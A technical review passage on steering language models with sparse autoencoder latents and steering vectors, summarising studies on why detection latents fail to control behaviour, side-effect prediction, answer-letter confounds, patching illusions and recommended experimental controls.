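Researchers usually steer with an SAE by finding latents that are active when a behaviour occurs and adding their decoder directions. This works only if the latents that respond to a behaviour also affect it, and often they don't. In the search for the toxic persona latent, for example, the latents whose activations rose most did not make the final list. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the highest activation statistics were not the best ones to steer with.

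### How a latent can detect without causing

SAE training chooses a latent's reading direction w and decoder direction v to rebuild activations, and takes no account of what the model's later layers do with v. For a small push of size α, the change in the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) is approximately

change in logits ≈ α J(h)v

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation h. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses this approximation to explain why some latents steer more cleanly than others. It also shows why detection and control can come apart. Whether a latent is active depends on w·h, while its effect depends on J(h)v.

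The latent may correlate with the behaviour without causing it, as a latent for apologies might with sycophancy. Suppressing that latent may remove the apology but leave the model just as sycophantic.

Clamping a latent that predicts a behaviour may also fail to change it because the model has several copies of the same information. Suppose two latents both have an activation of 1 when the model is about to give in, and a later layer triggers the behaviour if their sum exceeds 0.5. Clamping either latent to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the model still gives in unless both are clamped. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, involving three latents with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced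 those answers to placeholder text.

Later layers may also use a direction for something its label doesn't mention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied latents that were most active on passages where an AI describes its own limitations. Steering with these latents could also produce a contemplative voice in Qwen3 1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B, so the label correctly described when the latents were active but poorly predicted their effects.

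Even when an SAE decoder direction perfectly matches a known true feature, the match is only a correlation, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out. The paper tests causation by dividing an ablation's effect on the intended target by its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation does general damage.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles of a latent separately. They start by multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, after the model's usual final normalisation. This technique, the logit lens, gives every token a score for how strongly the direction promotes it. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, which I will call L here only as a set in the formulas:

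input score = share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are in L

A latent scores highly if it responds to the same words that its decoder direction promotes. The output score tests what happens under steering. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly increase the latent's activation. They then find the token in L that the model ranks highest, and combine its rank r and probability p:

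P = (1 − r/V) p
output score = P with steering − P without steering

V, the number of tokens in the vocabulary, is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in that token's probability.

Two latents in Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering did not produce text related to "primary", and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, which fits the hair-related words its decoder direction promotes.

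Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to see how common each type is. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents had high scores on both measures, and steering with those that did often had odd effects. One latent for "contact" had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". As with "primary" and "school", the model seemed to continue from "contact" instead of writing about it.

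Both scores were low in the middle layers, where researchers often look for behaviours. A low output score in those layers is not good evidence that a latent has no effect on behaviour, because the score only measures whether steering promotes one of 20 particular tokens. Sycophancy can be worded in many ways, so a latent could make a model more agreeable without making any of its 20 tokens much more likely after "In my experience,".

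For concepts with typical words, filtering by output score helps. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in steered continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 for all latents to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the score and the outcome use the same 20 tokens. The results on AxBench, where a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently, are more informative. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 2.

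| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering as first reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the earlier published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops any concept whose latent fails, so the filtered averages cover fewer concepts. The filter helps identify which latents are worth using, but it doesn't help someone steer a concept whose only known latent has failed.

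### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If a good description of when a latent is active also predicted its effects, SAEs with more interpretable latents should be better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs, 30 on each of three models, combining five SAE versions with six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability in the usual way, by how well a language model's descriptions of latents predicted their activations. They measured steering with the AxBench score, averaged over 100 latents per SAE.

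They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

where a pair of SAEs is in the same order if the more interpretable one also steers better. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the more interpretable SAE was the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents per token. At about 520 and 820 active latents it was slightly negative, though each of these estimates comes from only 15 SAEs.

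Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship. They therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they adopted, confidence depends only on the probability p of the most likely token:

C = −log p
ΔC = C with the latent amplified − C without it

For example, if the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. A large change in either direction counts as a sign that the latent matters. Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so it doesn't require the logit lens. The table shows the average steering scores, again out of 2.

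| Latents selected by | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection by confidence scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than selection by output score. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement, but that figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Selection by confidence did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE version, but clearly worse for one version in Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.143 and selection by output score scored 0.389. The best averages are still far below the maximum of 2.

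After selection by confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). Wang and colleagues conclude that once the effective latents have been found, interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs will steer best. The interpretability score still describes the SAE as a whole, so this result doesn't show that the effective latents are hard to interpret. The selection procedure also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. This probably inflated the steering scores and added noise, which would weaken any correlation. The safest conclusion is that a high interpretability score is a poor reason to choose one SAE over another for steering.

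### Latents that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct test, because the model's preference for the correct answer is a single number. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used eight question datasets and public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B and 4B. For each question, they measured the margin

m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the strongest wrong answer

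which is positive when the model prefers the correct answer. They presented the questions in three formats and changed the order of the options, to separate latents that respond to a question's content from those that respond to its layout.

The latents did predict errors. A classifier using their activations at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones on held-out questions, with an average AUROC of 0.715. It reached 0.569 with activations from the question text and 0.662 with activations from the options.

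Nourbakhsh and colleagues then screened the latents for artefacts. They measured how strongly each latent's activation depended on four things: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the options, and properties of the text such as its length or topic. They converted each measurement to a percentile among the latents tested. A latent's artefact risk is the highest of its four percentiles, and it fails the screen if this exceeds 0.80. Together with other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, the screen left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. From the best 300 of these, they chose 55 whose decoder directions pointed strongly towards the correct or the wrong answer, as measured by

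zⱼ vⱼ·(u_correct − u_wrong)

where u is the unembedding vector of an answer letter. They clamped each chosen latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one of three amounts, and measured the change in the margin. The table combines interventions on the question and on the options.

| | Chosen latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
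| Wrong answers corrected | 35 (0.19%) | 8 (0.06%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 (0.16%) | 13 (0.09%) |

The chosen latents had a larger effect on the margin than random ones and corrected a larger share of wrong answers. But they spoiled as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt, because the researchers tested each combination in five ways. After adjustment for intervention size, the larger effect on the margin was clear only for interventions on the options.

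When the format or the order of the options changed, the chosen latents were not detectably more likely than random ones to keep shifting the margin in the same direction. Activations at the last token of the prompt predicted errors better than activations in the question or the options, but intervening on the chosen latents there changed the margin less than intervening on random ones (0.154 compared with 0.237).

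For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses latents to detect hallucinations. Its latents changed the margin by an average of 1.76 at the last token, far more than the others, but did not correct a detectably larger share of wrong answers. Its classifier used 711 latents, of which 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where the classifier had selected them.

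That figure sounds worse than it is, because the screen grades latents relative to each other, so about a fifth of them will exceed 0.80 on each measurement. If the four measurements were independent, 59% of all latents would fail in any given setting. HalluSAE's latents fail more often than that, so they do seem unusually sensitive to format or topic, but failing doesn't prove that a latent tracks nothing else. A more serious problem for HalluSAE is that randomly chosen latents predicted errors almost as well (AUROC 0.761, compared with 0.775). Many latents evidently carry some information about whether an answer is wrong, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that those particular latents cause the error.

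The audit changed one latent at a time, so it would miss an error that several latents cause together. It also covers only two small models and questions with fixed answers.

### Does one latent have one effect?

Steering with a fixed direction assumes that the direction does much the same thing in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to check this. For each context in which latent j is active, they run the rest of the model from the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, then again with the latent's contribution removed. The effect of the ablation is

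Δⱼ = logits(ĥ − zⱼvⱼ) − logits(ĥ)

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent. Collecting Δⱼ over many contexts gives the latent's effect cloud, a set of up to 64 points, each with one coordinate per token in the vocabulary. The ablation always changes the activation along −vⱼ, so if the effects point in different directions, the difference must come from how later layers respond.

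FEGA scales every effect to length 1 and computes the average cosine similarity between pairs. A value near 1 means the latent's effects all point in nearly the same direction. A low value has several possible explanations, so the method also checks for simpler patterns among the effects, such as opposite effects along one line or effects confined to a few dimensions.

A latent can have the same function in every context and still fail the test for a single direction. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the logit for "apple" in one context and for "car" in another. These two effects have a cosine of zero.

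To test whether this happens in practice, Hoang and colleagues compared latents for stored facts with latents for operations that depend on the context. The fact latents came from a procedure that replaces latent activations in a prompt about one city with those from a prompt about another, and looks for latents that change the country the model names without changing other facts, such as the language. The operation latents were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word that followed a random sequence, or applying an invented rule like "every storpist is a stopin". One of the four tasks, translation, also required stored knowledge.

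The experiments used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table omits fact latents with fewer than eight usable contexts, as well as a few rare patterns.

| Pattern of effects | Operations, all SAEs | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Consistent single direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
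| Other low-dimensional structure | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Few latents of either kind had a consistent single direction of effect, but fact latents were much more likely than the other kind to have effects confined to a few dimensions (next row). Removing a latent for France, for example, might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, which would give several related directions of effect.

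The operation latents were important even though their effects were diffuse. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together from the TopK SAE, accuracy at matching words to labels fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Still, adding any one operation latent's decoder direction would not reliably produce a particular answer.

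How much this matters for behaviours is less clear. Sycophancy may mean praising a poem in one conversation and giving up a correct date in another, and these require different words. A latent could have diffuse effects on the logits and still make replies consistently more sycophantic. The procedure for finding fact latents was also so inclusive that it selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries. FEGA also tested removing latents at their natural activation levels, and stronger steering may have different effects.

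### Predicting side effects before steering

Activation is a poor guide to a latent's effect, so another way to screen latents without steering with each one would be useful. Duan tested whether statistics that take little compute can at least predict the side effects of steering. Duan took 300 latents from each of four models and added each one's decoder direction, always at the same strength, to a mixture of contexts, including some where the latent is normally inactive.

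It uses two measures of clean steering. Stability is the average cosine similarity between a latent's effects on the logits and their mean, so it is high when steering has a similar effect everywhere. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05. To compare latents with effects of different sizes, Duan also divides this number by the average size of the logit change.

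The predictors include the lengths of the reading and decoder directions, how often other latents are active at the same time, and the direct effect of the decoder direction on the logits. Another is crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. A crowded latent should have more side effects, because pushing along its direction also pushes along its neighbours'. A regression combined these predictors but left out the strength of the latent's activations. The table gives the rank correlation between the regression's predictions and the measured values on latents not used to fit it, followed by the best single predictor.

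| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Collateral | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Best single predictor | Crowding | Direct effect on logits | Length of reading direction | Direct effect on logits |
| Its correlation | 0.47 with collateral | 0.39 with collateral | 0.35 with stability | 0.46 with collateral |

Averaged over eight measures of steering, the combined predictions had correlations 0.19 to 0.45 higher than predictions from how often a latent is active, and 0.18 to 0.39 higher than predictions from how strongly it is active. Effect size may explain some of this apparent success, since a latent with a large direct effect on the logits tends to move more latents past a fixed threshold. After Duan removed differences in effect size and activation strength from the stability scores, the predictions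 still worked in three models, but not in Gemma.

A more practical test is whether the predictions can pick out good latents. Duan ranked unseen latents by predicted cleanliness, matched groups from the top and bottom on predicted effect size, and steered with both groups in new contexts. In GPT-2, the latents predicted to be clean had higher stability (0.61 compared with 0.54) and less collateral per unit of effect (3.5 compared with 4.0). In Pythia, only the improvement in stability was statistically clear. In Llama, collateral per unit of effect was 0.21 for the latents predicted to be clean and 0.28 for the others, but stability was about 0.2 in both groups. In Gemma, there was only a small reduction in collateral.

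The best predictor therefore varies between models. In GPT-2, crowded latents disturbed more of the other latents, but *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that crowded latents often need less steering to produce a given change in behaviour. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs of 32,000 latents with SAEs of 128,000, the statistics still predicted side effects, but screening improved stability instead of collateral, and only when it used the direct effect on the logits.

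## How can a steering result mislead?

A model may give in to users less often after a researcher adds a direction to its activations, but this does not show that the direction controls sycophancy. Steering may have damaged the text so badly that the model no longer gives recognisable answers, or it may have made the model favour answers labelled A. It may reduce sycophancy on most prompts but increase it on the rest. It may also act through a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary sycophancy. A test with a single strength and question format can miss all of these problems.

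### Effects that change with strength

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure both the damage and the benefits of steering. It tested 29 SAE latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at nine steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

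Even within the safe range, a latent's label was a poor guide to its side effects. Moving a latent for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. These figures are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how the model understood it.

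A label can also fit a latent's effects at one strength and not at another, as with the latents that gave Qwen a contemplative voice and Gemma a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled the Qwen3 1.7B latent "AI self-disclaimer", after phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, at five strengths. Word variety in the table is the number of different words divided by the total number, relative to unsteered replies.

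| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Replies flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Amplifying the latent reduced disclaimers much more than steering at −500 did, so a test at −500 alone would have given misleading support for the label. At −500, disclaimers became slightly rarer and the text stayed fluent. At +500, Qwen's contemplative voice often replaced the disclaimers, but most of these replies kept repeating the same phrases and only a minority were fully coherent.

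The latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Steering at a strength of −200 raised the share of replies using a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, with word variety at 98% of normal. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, so most replies still contained a disclaimer alongside the "we".

It is unclear how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other convincing case. However, Qwen's text was already repetitive at the steering strengths where its style changed, so the screen was unlikely to find a coherent second voice.

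### Broken text that passes the checks

The check behind the "flagged as broken" row detects very short replies, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character. It flagged nothing at +500, although word variety had fallen by more than half. A model that repeats whole phrases easily passes this check. In a sycophancy test, such a model might appear to have improved because it rarely says anything a grader would recognise as giving in.

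Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, using the average of −log p over its tokens. This can favour broken text over a coherent change of voice, because repetition is easier to predict. One latent made Qwen produce lists of words separated by commas, which were only about 1.3 times as surprising as normal text, while the replies in the contemplative voice were 6.8 times as surprising. A filter based on this measure would keep the lists and discard the contemplative replies, which are the more interesting result.

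### Several latents at once, and random directions

Suppressing three of Qwen's latents together did damage that suppressing any one of them did not, perhaps partly because the combined steering vector was longer. Three perpendicular vectors of length 500 add up to a vector of length 500√3 ≈ 866, and because these three overlap slightly, their sum had a length of about 955. A fair comparison would therefore suppress a single latent at about −1,000 rather than −500.

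Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made that comparison and tested 50 random directions at −1,000. All three kinds of steering changed the length and direction of the activations by about the same amount. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three latents, each with the same total push as the original three. "Placeholder text" means invented codes where the content should be, such as "Vc. 100+" listed as an ingredient in a soup recipe.

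| Steering | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 replies | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One of them alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The random directions caused different damage. They reduced word variety by a third, but in a smaller pilot 31 of 40 recipes still had a normal structure and sensible ingredients. The placeholder pattern was specific to the three original latents, though it appeared in fewer than one in ten replies. The difference between suppressing three latents and one is less certain, because it is based on seven cases against one.

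In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three latents together did more damage than suppressing one of them, mostly because the total push was larger. At the same setting, suppressing all three broke 20.8% of answers to unrelated questions, while suppressing the one broke none. Suppressing the one with the same total push as the three broke 12.5% and reduced word variety by as much as suppressing all three. Pushes of the same size in random directions broke none and left word variety at 0.90.

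That result also shows why a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. If a proposed sycophancy direction has a larger effect than random ones, the model is evidently sensitive to it. But the model might also be sensitive to many directions that have nothing to do with sycophancy, so other latents are a stricter control.

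### Does steering move the answer or its letter?

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs, and that for some concepts spurious biases explained much of the variation. One such bias is a preference for a particular answer letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to separate the letter from the answer it stands for.

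They used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. They built the steering vectors by taking a difference of means between activations recorded just before the answer, and always labelled the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. The vector from "taboo" to "expected" was therefore also a vector from "about to answer A" to "about to answer C".

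Gao and colleagues then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. If A now means "expected", a vector for the judgement should favour A, while a vector for the letter should favour C. The table shows how far steering shifted the log-likelihood gap between those two options, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The results are averaged over three pairs of judgements and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

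| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

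A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the vector adds x to the gap between the letters and s to the gap between the judgements, and does not affect the third option. With the original labels, both contribute, so x + s = 4.63. In the next three rows, two judgements swap letters, and each effect cancels out of the other's column on average. Those rows therefore give x ≈ 3.63 and s ≈ 0.92, which sum to nearly the original effect. When all three letters move, the same calculation predicts shifts of x − s/2 ≈ 3.2 and s − x/2 ≈ −0.9, and the observed averages are 3.0 and −0.7. By this estimate, almost four fifths of the vector's apparent effect on judgements came from its effect on letters.

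Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and changed the order of the rows, for a total of 108 combinations. The effect was weaker with the new symbols, but still followed a symbol's place in its set (C, Z or 3) more than the row where it appeared. In three of the models (all but Qwen2.5 7B), it also followed the symbol more than the judgement.

To find which part of the vector caused the letter effect, they computed the gradient of the gap between the letters' logits with respect to the activation for many prompts, then used SVD to find the leading directions of these gradients. The part of the steering vector within this small subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part did not make the rest of the vector better at steering the judgement, so this kind of contamination is hard to clean up afterwards.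 It's easier to vary the letters when building the contrast data, so that they cancel in the average.

The problem did not appear on a dataset of actions that people judge as bad, OK or good, where steering followed the judgement under all five new labellings. But Gao and colleagues steered the middle layers in that test, whereas in the main test they steered about three quarters of the way through the model. The choice of layer may explain the better result, because on NormBank the letter effect outweighed the judgement only in the later layers.

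Multiple-choice questions can also lead a researcher to reject a steering vector that works. A published sycophancy vector for two Llama 2 chat models lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48. In free-form replies, it increased sycophancy by 1.11, as scored by a panel of language models whose ratings closely matched human ones.

### Averages that hide reversals

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions for each vector and testing it on 500 others. Steering made the answer showing the behaviour less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. The average effect can still be positive if the increases in likelihood are larger than the decreases.

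The effect of a fixed steering vector d, like that of a single latent, depends on the gradient of the model's preference at the current activation, which varies between prompts. If d and the gradient are more than 90° apart, steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

As mentioned earlier, steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed closely with their mean and when the two groups were well separated along it. If the differences all have length r, their average cosine similarity with the mean is

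average cosine = ‖d‖ / r

because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, or a cosine below 0.25.

Braun measured separation as the gap between the two groups' average projections onto d, divided by their typical spread. Separation along a direction other than d can mislead. Linear discriminant analysis separated the groups completely even for behaviours that steered badly. Braun had only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, and with so few points some direction will separate almost any two groups.

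Close agreement between the differences does not guarantee effective steering either. Braun tried seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, some of which included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. With certain instruction prompts, a vector built from only ten pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all the data, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The likely reason is that the same instruction appeared in every pair, so its wording added the same vector to every difference. A component shared by every difference raises their agreement even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

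Steering vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours but often failed on different questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours are hard to approximate with any single direction, which better prompts wouldn't fix. But every answer was A or B, or Yes or No, so some of the reversals may reflect a preference for particular answer tokens.

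### Directions that the model doesn't normally use

Even a reliable effect may not show how the model produces the behaviour on its own. A stricter test than adding a vector is to swap in the projection from another prompt, which researchers call patching. For a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

Here h* is the activation from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that even this test can mislead. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

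v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The activation's value along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. Its value along the dormant direction can affect the output, but is the same on both prompts. Patching either direction alone therefore has no effect. Patching along a single vector that combines them can change the output, because the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction determines how far the activation moves along the dormant one.

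A network with three hidden units shows how this works. It takes an input x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is zero for every input, so the third carries the whole signal. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch from an input of 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have replaced the input, although the third unit hasn't changed.

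Ablation doesn't always expose the problem. The second unit is already zero, so setting it to zero has no effect, which would correctly show that the network doesn't use it. But ablating v changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 1) and the output to zero, which would look like proof that the network relies on v.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model encodes whether that name came first or second. They trained a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward layer so that patching along it would reverse this information. They then measured how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch closed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

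| | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| After removing the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patching every coordinate | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. The residual stream is a safer place to look for directions because all the information from earlier layers at that token must pass through it. In a feed-forward layer, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions had no effect on the layer's output, so there were many possible disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

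In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a true direction. In the small network, part of the third unit's direction is also disconnected, because lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

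That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along it after rescaling it to length 1 gives the full change, to 5, but so does patching along the misleading direction's remainder, rescaled in the same way. The network has only one output, so only one direction, (0, 2, 1), can affect that output, and both remainders lie along this direction. The test therefore can't distinguish true from misleading directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the two directions are artificial here, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

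The dispute about GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model often share a task, so closing nearly half the gap from one layer is a large effect. Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that this is a fact about the model's geometry, not an illusion. Patching the whole layer gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on splitting a vector into parts. Replacing the layer's activations with those from the other prompt didn't shift the answer towards the wrong name, so the trained direction is a poor explanation of how GPT-2 normally does the task.

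Ordinary steering can mislead more easily than patching because it can do so without the disconnected part. In the small network, adding α to the second unit raises the output by 2α, although that unit is zero for every input.

### Controls for a steering claim

A convincing test of a proposed sycophancy direction would include at least five controls.

1. Steer at several strengths in both directions. At each one, report word variety and general accuracy next to the rate of sycophancy, and base the claim on the range where the first two stay near normal.
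2. Compare the direction with many random vectors of the same length. A direction with no special effect has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones. For a harder comparison, draw the random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, or use unrelated latents that are active on the same prompts.
3. Use prompts and formats that played no part in building the direction. Report the share of prompts that move the wrong way as well as the average, shuffle the answer letters, and score some free-form replies.
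4. Ablate the direction in ordinary conversations as well as adding it. If the direction lies inside an attention or feed-forward layer, also patch the whole layer to check that it contributes to the behaviour.
5. Apply the same steering to unrelated tasks, such as recipes and arithmetic, and read a sample of the replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's automatic screen accepted the comma-separated lists as a coherent change of style, and they discovered the mistake only by reading them.

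## Which method does best in direct comparisons?

In comparisons on the same task, methods that use labels usually do best. A difference of means or an ordinary linear probe detects a named concept better than PCA or an SAE, and a written instruction often steers the model better than any of them. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance which behaviour to look for, but the main benchmarks don't test that situation, and they don't include whitened SVD.

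### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

The broadest comparison is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested about a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. The 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples. Half were replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were Gemma's own replies to other instructions.

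In the detection test, each method scores every token in a passage, and Wu and colleagues combine these scores into one per passage. They then compute the AUROC for each concept. Some passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense, which makes the test harder.

In the steering test, Gemma answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

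score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

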